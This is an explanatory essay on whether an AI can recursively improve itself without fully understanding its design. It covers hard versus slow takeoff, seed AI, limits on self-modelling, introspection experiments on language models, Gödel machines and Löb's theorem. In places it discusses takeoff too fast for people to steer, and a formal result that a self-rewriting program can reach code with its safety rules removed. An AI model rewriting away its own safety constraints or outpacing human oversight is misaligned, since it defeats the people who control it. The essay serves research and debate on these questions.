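# Can AI Improve Itself Without Fully Understanding Its Own Design? The Arguments for a Hard and a Slow Takeoff

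## What a hard takeoff is, and why self-understanding became part of the argument

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman artificial intelligence in minutes to months, too fast for people to steer. A slow takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades, which gives people and institutions time to respond. Writers also call a hard takeoff a fast takeoff or "foom", and a slow takeoff a soft takeoff. In most versions of both scenarios, the rise comes from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system gets better at designing AI systems and each improvement makes the next one easier.

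Since around 2000, people who take this idea seriously have disagreed about whether an AI's understanding of its own design would limit its ability to improve itself. An engineer who wants to improve a machine usually needs to know how it works. If the same is true of an AI that redesigns itself, then how fast it improves, and perhaps whether it improves at all, depends on how well it can understand its own design. Some people doubt that a mind can fully understand itself, or expect its design to grow faster than its understanding. Others reply that it doesn't need to understand the whole, because it can improve one component at a time, keep whatever changes test well, or share the work among many minds that each understand a part.

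### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

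The reasoning for the first round is fairly sound. People built the machine, and it designs better than people do, so it should be able to design a better machine, as long as a better one is possible. One weakness is that Good compared the machine with any one person, while a large team would presumably build it. The later rounds also assume that each machine's extra skill is enough to find the next improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and restates it as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

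Good's argument doesn't establish how much the machine must know about itself to design better machines, because its design skill follows from his definition of ultraintelligence. If that skill requires a thorough understanding of its own workings, an ultraintelligent machine has that understanding by definition, and otherwise it may not need it. The definition also doesn't help with a machine somewhat short of ultraintelligence, which is where many accounts of a takeoff begin.

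Good wrote at the outset that the human designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. But he soon allowed that they might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics, or how language carries meaning, since a large artificial neural network would mostly take care of it. The designers would have to choose the network's parameters correctly and connect it properly to its inputs and outputs, which they would learn to do by successive approximation, with much speculation early on. The machine would then learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. On this picture, people could build a mind while understanding it much less well than the method of making it.

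He also mentioned ways to improve machines that require little insight of any kind. He guessed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, spending twice as much might produce an ultraintelligent one. A machine that refused to design its own replacement, as one did in a science fiction story he cited, could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Of the designs that later machines would produce, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

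### Seed AI

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already ultraintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the hard takeoff, wanted to know how a much weaker program could become ultraintelligent, and he made self-understanding central to his plan. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and explained it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to create nanotechnology.

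Another member of the list, Rob Harris, asked what "understand" meant. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) pointed him to four steps: represent, notice, understand, invent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky's near-book-length work on making such a system benevolent, later explained the steps in a glossary. An AI represents a thing when it has data structures that can hold the information, and notices it when it can tell a sensible representation from random numbers. It understands the thing when it sees what the thing does, why it has the features it has, and how it fits into something larger. It invents when it starts from a goal such as rapid transportation and arrives at a bicycle. Yudkowsky held that nobody can take these steps out of order, so an AI could not, for example, invent a better memory for itself before it understood what its memory was for. People who think understanding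 is unnecessary reject this ordering.

In the same work, Yudkowsky made an early comparison of the two speeds, using a table that lists a cautious forecaster's assumptions beside a cautious engineer's. The forecaster assumes a slow takeoff, with months or years to reach greater-than-human intelligence, while the engineer should prepare for a hard takeoff, with weeks or hours to superintelligence. The forecaster also assumes that an AI needs nearly human intelligence before self-improvement can take off, but the engineer should allow that a self-modifying system with no general intelligence might start an open-ended build-up. These assumptions are safety margins, which Yudkowsky compared to designing a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. But he added that he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

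Writers have never agreed on the time limits for hard and soft takeoffs. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said a soft takeoff would take years and a hard one perhaps less than 100 hours, with no more obvious warning than an avalanche. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* page counts anything from minutes to months as hard. A three-month rise would be slow by the 2001 table and hard by the wiki, so it helps to check which scale an author is using.

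### The three stages of 2001

Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (August 2001), named for his design document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, divided the future development of AI into three stages.

1. The builders reach for general intelligence. The system already modifies itself, but unintelligently: rules of thumb adjust other rules of thumb, and no deliberate thought goes into it.
2. The AI applies general intelligence to its own design. It comes to understand that design, and it moves from the programming language its builders used into machine code that it has written itself.
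3. The AI's skills, above all its skills at design, rise to human level, or it acquires more computing power, or both, until it goes past the human level. Yudkowsky expected the builders' work by this time to look more like teaching than programming.

The same post defines a hard takeoff as under way once the AI has begun a course of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. The definition doesn't specify how long this takes. Yudkowsky warned readers not to confuse the start of a hard takeoff with the moment an AI first edits its own code, or with the end of the second stage. He guessed that it would come after the AI had begun to think in a humanlike way but well before it equaled a human. For safety planning, he would assume that it could begin in either of the first two stages.

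Yudkowsky closed by writing that he knew how to do many things that ought to be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but did not know whether they were necessary. This presumably applies to self-understanding too, since it is central to the second stage. He had a route to a hard takeoff that involves self-understanding, but no argument that every route must involve it.

### Understanding of parts and wholes

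The fullest early statement is Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), published in 2007 as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He wrote that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after the AI had achieved "significant holonic understanding and general intelligence". In *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence*, he explained that "holonic" covers both how elements combine into systems and how systems break down into elements. An AI with holonic understanding of itself can trace its design from the parts to the whole and back.

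Yudkowsky expected this understanding to come slowly, and he described four levels of it:

- At the lowest, the AI can rewrite code without changing what the code does, as an optimizing compiler does when it makes a program run faster. He did not count this as real understanding.
- Next, it grasps simple purposes. It can see what two different ways of storing the same kind of list have in common.
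- Then it can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly the right concept comes to mind, to particular algorithms, and so can invent and test new ones.
- At the highest, it can trace a continuous line from the idea of intelligence, through its own thinking, down to its source code and data, and can add a new process that contributes to intelligence.

The weaker the AI, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. So a young seed AI would have to begin with small parts and with clear performance measures that its programmers supplied. At first its contributions would be tiny compared with theirs.

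The same chapter explains why recursion matters. In what Yudkowsky called a weakly self-improving process, a constant force acts on a growing store, as natural selection does on genes and human brains do on culture. Cultural knowledge accumulates faster and faster, but the brains stay the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains go back into the improver. Yudkowsky did not derive a growth rate from this distinction. He wrote that, because a seed AI would start out very weak, the record of human culture gives no reason to expect at least exponential growth early on, or at most exponential growth later.

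A leading advocate of the hard takeoff tied self-improvement to self-understanding before the critics did, and he made self-understanding a condition of the gains that matter most. But he asked only for "significant" understanding, which is much less than full understanding. Even at the highest level he described, the AI's inventions might turn out to be no better than what they replaced, so he did not require the AI to know in advance what every change would do. A proof that no mind can understand itself completely would therefore leave his position largely unaffected.

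### Three things "full understanding" can mean

A family that wants to improve its house may have complete plans showing every beam, pipe and cable. They may be able to predict what any alteration would do, such as whether removing a wall would make the floor above sag or whether tighter windows would make the bedrooms damp. Or they may only know enough about boilers to install a better one.

The plans correspond to a complete self-description, a full record of a system's design that the system can read. This is the weakest sense of full self-understanding, since a family can own the plans without knowing which walls hold up the roof. Foreseeing the result of any alteration corresponds to predictive self-understanding, the strongest sense, which probably no architect has for an old house. Knowing about boilers corresponds to component understanding, which is enough knowledge of one part to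 improve that part. It requires neither the plans nor the foresight, and most home improvement relies on it. But because parts interact, a person who knows everything about windows may still cause damp by fitting tight ones.

People arguing about self-improving AI often switch between these meanings. Some show that predictive self-understanding is out of reach and conclude that self-improvement is too, though component understanding might have been enough. Others point out that a program can read its own source code, as if that showed it could tell a good change from a bad one.

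### Possible is not the same as fast

Whether an AI can improve itself without fully understanding its design is a separate question from how fast it would do so. Contributors to the Alignment Forum distinguish a hard takeoff from a soft one only by speed, and say that both can lead to the same outcome.

Evolution shows that a process can improve a design without understanding it, at least given enough time. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization* describes evolution as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero, yet it produced the human brain. But evolution was extremely slow. By his figures, the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to what is typical of primates, over some five million years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. This compares only raw capacity, not how well either system uses it, but it shows that the time one process takes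 is a poor guide to how long another will take.

The objections divide the same way, into those about whether AI can improve itself and those about how fast. If a mind must understand its whole design before it can improve on it, and no mind can, then self-improvement stalls however fast the hardware is. If each experiment takes weeks on scarce computers, self-improvement may be possible but still take decades. Much of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about pace. Answering one kind of objection doesn't answer the other, though people on both sides often argue as if it did.

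### What there is to understand in a language model

Yudkowsky pictured an AI whose mind was source code that programmers would write and the AI would later read and rewrite. Developers build today's language models differently, and such a system might understand or change three separate things: its training code, its weights and its scaffold. The training code is an ordinary program, written for engineers to read. It starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text, so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training then rewards good answers and successful work. The resulting numbers are the weights. There are billions of them or more, nobody chose them individually, and they hold most of what the model can do. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the finished model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working,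 for instance by letting it run a program, read the error message and try again.

These differ greatly in how easy they are to read and change. An AI that can program can read a scaffold and edit it in minutes without changing the weights. It can also read and edit training code, but the edits have no effect until someone runs the training again, which produces a successor with new weights. In 2002, Goertzel made a similar distinction between self-modification that leaves a brain's low-level learning machinery fixed and self-modification that rebuilds the neurons. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: Seed AI milestones* that the first kind amounts to learning, and that strong self-improvement begins when the machinery itself changes. In this sense, editing a scaffold is closer to learning, while editing training code is closer to rebuilding the neurons.

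A model with access to its own weights file has a complete and exact record of the network that does its thinking, but it would learn very little from the file about why it behaves as it does. People who read the file learn no more, which is why there are researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. In 1965, Good guessed at a vast neural network that would learn by reinforcement, so its designers wouldn't need a detailed knowledge of meaning. His guess turned out closer to today's models than the seed AI did.

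## Whether a system can hold a complete model of itself

One objection to self-improving AI is that a mind has no room for a complete model of itself. In a debate about the odds of an intelligence explosion in LessWrong's *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3*, a commenter argued that a representation of a mind must carry at least as much information as the mind does. A complete representation of itself would therefore fill the mind, leaving no room to study it. A mind that can't study its own design presumably can't improve it either.

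Skeptics of a hard takeoff have also asked how many atoms it takes to simulate an atom. It seems to take at least one, so a perfect simulation of a computer would need a computer at least as big. One reply is that it takes at most one, since an atom already behaves exactly like itself. That is true, but using an atom as its own simulation doesn't let anyone predict what it will do.

The idea that a mind cannot fully understand itself is older than AI forums. According to a well-known saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) took the limiting theorems of logic as a hint that a mind able to represent its own structure could never represent all of it.

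### The capacity argument at its strongest

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed possible limits on self-improvement, including the argument that a system can't hold a complete model of itself. According to this argument, a system would need all of its memory to model itself, which would leave none for recording the result. If it wrote the result to external memory, that memory would become part of the system, so the model would have to cover it too, and the problem would repeat endlessly. Yampolskiy also suggested that the intelligence a system needs to understand itself may rise exponentially with its complexity, noting that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. A system might therefore understand its own design fully at first, then lose that understanding as it improves. Yampolskiy called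 this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make a version of this argument from physics in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They treat any measurement as requiring a physical standard, such as a meter stick, that the observer has to carry around. A standard that reads a given number of bits generally takes more than that number of bits to build, so its readings can't give a count of its own parts. From this they prove that no finite system can fully determine its own powers of observation, and that no component can fully determine those of another component. Adding a supervising layer doesn't help, because the same limit applies to the supervisor. They conclude that a system's model of itself is at best a rule of thumb.

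This is probably the most general form of the argument, but the theorem also applies to one system observing another, not just to self-knowledge. Fields and colleagues point out that, for classical systems, it follows from an older result that no finite series of measurements with limited precision can establish everything a black box does. Engineers face the same limit when they study a jet engine, yet they have improved jet engines a great deal. If they can improve an engine without knowing everything about it, it's unclear why a system would need complete knowledge of itself to improve itself.

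A more recent version of the argument concerns point of view. The blog post *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) asks how an AI could see its own code from the outside, as a programmer does. Most of its answer is quoted from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The quoted text uses Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved to argue that part of any system must stay hidden from that system. But Gödel's proof works by building a statement of arithmetic that refers to itself, so it relies on a system being able to describe itself. The quoted text also makes the better point that a model's weights aren't readable in the way that code is, but people can't read them that way either.

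### Programs that carry their own description

The capacity argument is partly correct. A computer with *n* bits of storage can be in 2ⁿ states, and it takes *n* bits to specify an arbitrary one. So it can't store a full record of its exact state along with anything else. Self-improvement doesn't require such a record, though. A designer needs the design, which can be much shorter than a record of the running machine's state and can be stored outside working memory.

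It may still seem that a design which includes its own description must go on forever. Programmers get around this with self-printing programs, or quines, which output their own source code without reading it from a file. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, discuss one in the programming language Python. A slightly shorter version is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
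```

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a slot, `%r`, for a copy of the template. The final instruction puts a quoted copy of the template into the slot, turns the double percent sign into a single one, and prints the result, which matches the program character for character. No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole text. The program doesn't need to contain a complete copy because it stores one part of itself and computes the rest.

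The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, known as the second recursion theorem. Write φ(e) for whatever function the program *e* computes. Let *f* be any procedure that takes in a program, always finishes, and gives back a program. Then there is some program *e* for which

φ(e) = φ(f(e)).

In words, however a procedure rewrites programs, at least one program behaves exactly the same before and after the rewriting.

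To prove this, for any program *u*, let d(u) be the program that runs *u* on *u*'s own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Let *v* be the program that computes f(d(x)) for any text x, and set e = d(v). Running *e* means running *v* on *v*'s own text, which produces f(d(v)), or f(e), and then running f(e). So *e* and f(e) do the same thing.

The theorem lets a programmer write any program as though it already had its own source code. If *f* turns a text into a program that prints that text, the result is a self-printing program. If *f* turns a program into a simulation of its first T steps, the result is a program that simulates itself for up to T steps. The mathematician Nigel Cutland named this "introspection". Without the time limit, the simulation might never finish.

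In the late 1940s, John von Neumann applied the same idea to physical machines. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller that operates both. The machine carries a tape describing these three components. When it reproduces, the controller has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the machine.

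Von Neumann's machine uses the description on its tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids Yampolskiy's regress. If someone adds a fourth component to the machine and describes it on the tape, the offspring inherit it. Later generations also inherit random changes to that part of the tape, some of which will be useful.

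Von Neumann thought this explained how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He proposed "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", and above which each machine could build one more capable than itself. He never defined the size exactly, and by complexity he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things. But his design refutes the claim that a machine can only build something simpler than itself.

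### Two terabytes of numbers

Suppose a language model has a trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. The network then takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A program can read the file in 2,000 one-gigabyte pieces, holding only one in memory at a time. If the description must include the disk itself, it can do so with a single line saying that the disk holds a copy of the weights, much like the slot in the self-printing program.

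The code that trained the model is far smaller than the weights. A training program of 100,000 lines, at 50 characters a line, takes up five megabytes, which is 400,000 times smaller than the weights. The weights also depend on the training data, which may take up more space than the weights themselves. But an engineer who wants to change how the next model learns will mostly work on the code.

So a complete self-description is easy to get, but predictive self-understanding is harder. The file records the value of every weight but not what would happen if one of them were different. Finding that out usually requires changing the weight and running the network. Reading the file directly wouldn't help the model much either. Even if each weight took only one token, the unit of text that a language model reads, and the model could read a million tokens at once, it would have to read the file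 in a million parts. It could write a program to search the file instead, but it would need to know what to search for.

A complete description doesn't guarantee progress, even for ordinary code. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing program run on its own source code. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and soon reach a version it can't improve. The figures are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. The program stalls despite having its entire source code, because running faster doesn't give it new optimization methods.

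### No general test for improvement

Some limits on self-knowledge remain. Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. So no procedure can decide, for every possible new version of a system, whether it is better than the current one.

No procedure can always tell whether a new version of a system is an improvement. For any program P, one could write a new version that runs P to the end, discards the result, and then behaves like a version already known to be better. This new version is an improvement if P finishes, but it hangs and is useless if P never does. A procedure that could always recognize improvements could therefore be used to tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

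The result rules out a test that works for every possible change, but not one that works for many useful changes. A compiler can make a program faster without changing its output, and it can be right each time because it makes only the kinds of changes its developers understand. An AI can also always run a new version of itself for a fixed time and see how well it does. This gives no guarantee about what happens later, but human engineers work under the same limit. No possible program could avoid every mistake about its own improvement, but a self-improving system only has to be better than its predecessor.

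A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as better. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that has improved at chess with one that has improved at poker. It is also hard to test for abilities that exceed those of the person writing the test. Bugs that are harmless in one generation can accumulate over many until they cause harm, including in the part of the system that judges new versions. These problems don't depend on whether the system has a complete model of itself, and they would also arise if people improved the AI by hand.

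### Why the information limit rarely binds

Another surviving limit is on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. The Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic information, of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a program takes in nothing from outside and makes no random choices, its millionth version can be described by giving the original program and the number one million. That number takes about 20 bits, plus a small overhead for the instructions, so the program gains about 20 bits of algorithmic information over a million rounds. Matt Mahoney proved a bound of this sort, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Yampolskiy took it to imply that self-improvement would add very little knowledge in practice.

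Yudkowsky replied to this argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*, accepting the mathematics but denying that Kolmogorov complexity measures ability. A program that stores random bits becomes more complex but no smarter. He also imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. Everything this civilization learns still counts as 400 bits of complexity, because the original program determines all of it, yet the civilization would be far more capable than the program's code.

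DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and a learning method, both short, and reached superhuman play without using any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by the standard measures of information, it learned almost nothing. They argue that those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the best moves are already implicit in the rules, whereas most of a real player's work is finding those moves.

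Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They find the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed limit on computation, then count the information in that model, leaving out whatever still looks random. The area between a network's prediction-error curve during training and its final error gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Computation alone can increase epiplexity, so by this measure even a closed program can learn a lot.

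AI systems aren't closed in any case. A system that reads new text, runs experiments or lets users correct it gains information that its original program did not determine. A gigabyte of unpredictable measurements contains eight billion bits, while a million rounds of closed rewriting add 20. A system can also become faster without gaining algorithmic information. On a processor ten times as fast, it can do ten times as much work in a day.

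Similar reasoning refutes the argument that nothing can create a mind smarter than itself because anything able to create that mind would already have its intelligence. Yampolskiy gives a version of this argument as a tentative proof by contradiction, but the proof equates being able to solve a problem now with being able to solve it after a series of changes. Yudkowsky compared the idea to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

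Yudkowsky did accept one limit, which is that a mind without senses could not go beyond what such a simulated civilization could work out, so it could never settle some mathematical questions. Physics also limits the speed and memory of any computer, and some games, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution that no intelligence can beat. But these limits seem very distant, and Yampolskiy, who collected more possible obstacles than most people, concluded that current systems probably have plenty of room to improve before they reach them.

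### The introspection threshold

Even if a complete self-description is easy to produce, a system may still need one and need to be able to use it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument, suggesting that self-improving AI has a threshold like the one von Neumann described for self-reproduction, but for introspection. They suggest that errors accumulate below this threshold until improvement stalls or reverses, while a system above it can make real gains in each round. By introspection they mean the ability to simulate one's own operation well enough to find faults and choose changes, which doesn't imply consciousness.

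Their formal model is a program that reads its own source, simulates itself for at most T steps, scores the result, and writes a modified version. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists, provided that the simulating, scoring and modifying steps always finish. They then prove several things about it:

- It can reach any program whatsoever through a finite series of rewrites, and no part of its working code is permanently off limits, including any safety rule written there.
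- A system that can make any edit to any part of itself must have the same structure as their program: a working body, a description of that body, and something that reads the description.
- No scoring procedure can correctly judge every possible rewrite, which is Rice's theorem again.

They also show that, with a suitable scoring step, the program is equivalent to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

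The result about reaching any program is less impressive than it sounds, because the program in the proof doesn't select for improvements. It accepts every change and tries all possible texts in order of length until it reaches the right one. For a target of only 1,000 bits, this could take around 10³⁰¹ steps.

The result about structure assumes that nothing outside the system gives it its own source code, and that the system itself computes each change, which excludes random mutation. The first assumption excludes the most obvious case in practice, a model whose developers give it a copy of its weights and training code. Zhang and colleagues recognize this, and say that such a system isn't fully autonomous because it still depends on outside support. That may be fair as a definition, but it doesn't show that such a system will stop improving.

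The proof also seems to assume that the system writes out every new version of itself in full. The argument is that a system which can edit any part of itself must be able to output its entire source, since each new version includes the unchanged parts. But a program that edits a file in place can leave the rest alone without ever reading it. A system also needs far less than the ability to make any edit to any part if it improves one component at a time or shares the work among many copies, as people in the 2010 thread suggested it could.

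The threshold remains a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues state it as a claim about their formal model and say that it doesn't guarantee rising performance. They leave open whether there is a sharp threshold or only a gradual slope. They base their claim that current language models are below the threshold on a review of experiments, not on Kleene's theorem. From that review they conclude that models have only "quasi-introspection": partial knowledge of their own abilities, weak prediction of their own behavior, and unreliable detection of their own errors.

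### What language models can report about themselves

It's hard to test whether a language model can observe its own workings, because it was trained on many descriptions of people doing so and can imitate them. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by inserting a concept into the network's internal activity and asking the model about it. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey then added the pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

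A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something and then named the right concept. The report had to come before the model mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward answering yes can't explain the result.

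The failures were often odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When injections were stronger, the concept tended to dominate its answers completely. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested some awareness of the concept in 2 of 50 trials.

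In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as its own if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity. This suggests that the model's answer drew on a record of its earlier internal state, although an outsider could tamper with that record.

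Results depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models can detect concepts injected while they were processing earlier text, but that a plain question barely reveals this ability. With the simplest prompt, injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, and "no" remained the most likely answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model that half the trials contain an injection, and grades detecting the injection separately from naming the concept. This distinction is useful because a model may detect an injection without identifying the concept. In Lindsey's study, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials when researchers injected a random pattern at high strength, even though the pattern represented no concept.

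Researchers still dispute whether models know more about themselves than an outsider could learn. In one study reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model that had been trained on examples of that behavior. Another group tested 21 models on their judgments about grammar and found no such advantage. In that group's view, a model's self-reports matched its own behavior about as well as they matched the behavior of similar models.

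Even on the most favorable reading, noticing one planted word in five falls well short of understanding a design, or of what the introspection threshold would require. But self-improvement doesn't require introspection. Lindsey had direct access to the network's internal activity, and so knew which concept was active on every trial. A model with access to a copy of itself could take the same measurements without relying on the copy's reports.

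## Whether a system must prove that a change is safe before making it

Tests on a copy show how the copy behaves during the tests, but it may behave differently later. A more cautious system would not change itself until it had a mathematical proof that the change was an improvement. This standard requires a good deal of predictive self-understanding, though the system only has to predict the effects of the changes it makes.

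### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design that meets this standard. A Gödel machine runs for T steps, where T may be unknown, and receives rewards along the way. At step t, it tries to maximize the expected total of its remaining rewards,

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

though any other goal would do if the designers could write it as a formula. The machine works as follows:

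1. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, such as a standard learning algorithm, which may be quite bad. A proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher has a list of axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the instruction costs, how rewards arise, what the designers know about the environment, and the goal. They also include the full text of the initial program, proof searcher and all. This creates no infinite regress, for the same reason that a self-printing program doesn't.
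3. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Such a program can add an axiom, a theorem that follows from earlier lines, or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so it cannot write an invalid proof. It also proposes some new code, which Schmidhuber calls the "switchprog".
4. The searcher looks for a proof that, at some stated time, running the switchprog has higher expected utility than keeping the current program and searching on.
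5. When it finds one, the machine checks that the stated time has not yet passed, waits for it, and hands control to the switchprog. The new code can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is "globally optimal". The alternative in step 4 includes everything the searcher might find later. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, waiting would have the higher expected utility, so the machine could not prove that it should switch and would not get stuck with the first small gain. The machine's proof also accounts for any further rewrites the new program would make, so it needs no separate proof that its successor will be good at improving itself.

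This kind of optimality is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem shows only that switching now beats waiting, given the axioms, the goal and the initial searcher. The new program could still be far from the best possible one. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. If one of them is the false claim that a memory chip never makes errors, the proof guarantees nothing. Schmidhuber recognizes that real hardware makes errors and suggests a version of the machine that reasons about them with probabilities.

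### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some useful changes have short proofs. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to make, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or not making it. Schmidhuber also imagines a world in which pressing a lever always brings a reward. A machine that starts with a long period of unrewarded preparation could easily prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever.

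Most changes that improve real AI systems are hard to prove beneficial in advance. If an engineer changes how a language model learns from its mistakes, whether the next model will be better depends on the training text, what the network picks up from it, and what users later ask for. A proof would need axioms about all of these. The axioms could express uncertainty, but someone would still have to write them down, and the machine would have to derive the expected result of a training run from them. AI systems can now prove exactly stated theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but nobody has stated exactly what makes a language model better.

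The search is also extremely slow at first. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones exponentially less. In a language with 64 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10³⁶. On a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, the program's first step could take some 40 billion years to arrive. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor includes this slowdown. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but only after the slow searcher had found the first proof. Designers could help by supplying useful theorems as extra axioms, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

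*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any fixed proof-checking system misses infinitely many improvements because they have no proof in that system. For example, a new program may solve a problem on which the old one runs forever. To prove that this is an improvement, the system must prove that the old program never stops, and no proof system can do that for every program that never stops.

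Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with a rewrite that has no proof of its usefulness either. That seems wrong, because people often adopt improvements after trying them out, without proof. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning systems similarly measured their rewards from time to time and undid self-modifications that had not led to faster gains. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but no practical system works like a full Gödel machine, while the earlier systems ran on real computers and solved a fairly complex task.

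### Löb's theorem

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, an AI that relies on proof has trouble proving that a successor that does the same is safe. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that opening it is safe. It designs a faster successor that uses the same rule and axioms. The successor is meant to find proofs the first AI hasn't found, so the first AI can't check each of the successor's decisions in advance. It needs to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

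This looks easy. The successor opens a valve only if T proves that doing so is safe, and whatever T proves is true. But the first AI also reasons in T, so it would have to prove, within T, that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can do this. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

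*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the plain conclusion that a proof system cannot trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if T proves S, then φ". If T proved S, it could also prove that it had proved S, and φ would follow from the two together. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves that if S is provable, φ is provable too. Now assume that T also proves that if φ is provable, φ is true. Then T proves that if S is provable, φ is true. This statement is S, so T has proved S and, by the reasoning above, also proves φ.

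In the plant, the first AI can prove "if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. So it can vouch for the successor only on decisions that it could have justified itself. If the missing principle were added to T for every statement, applying it to 0 = 1 would let T prove that 0 = 1, and from there that opening any valve is safe.

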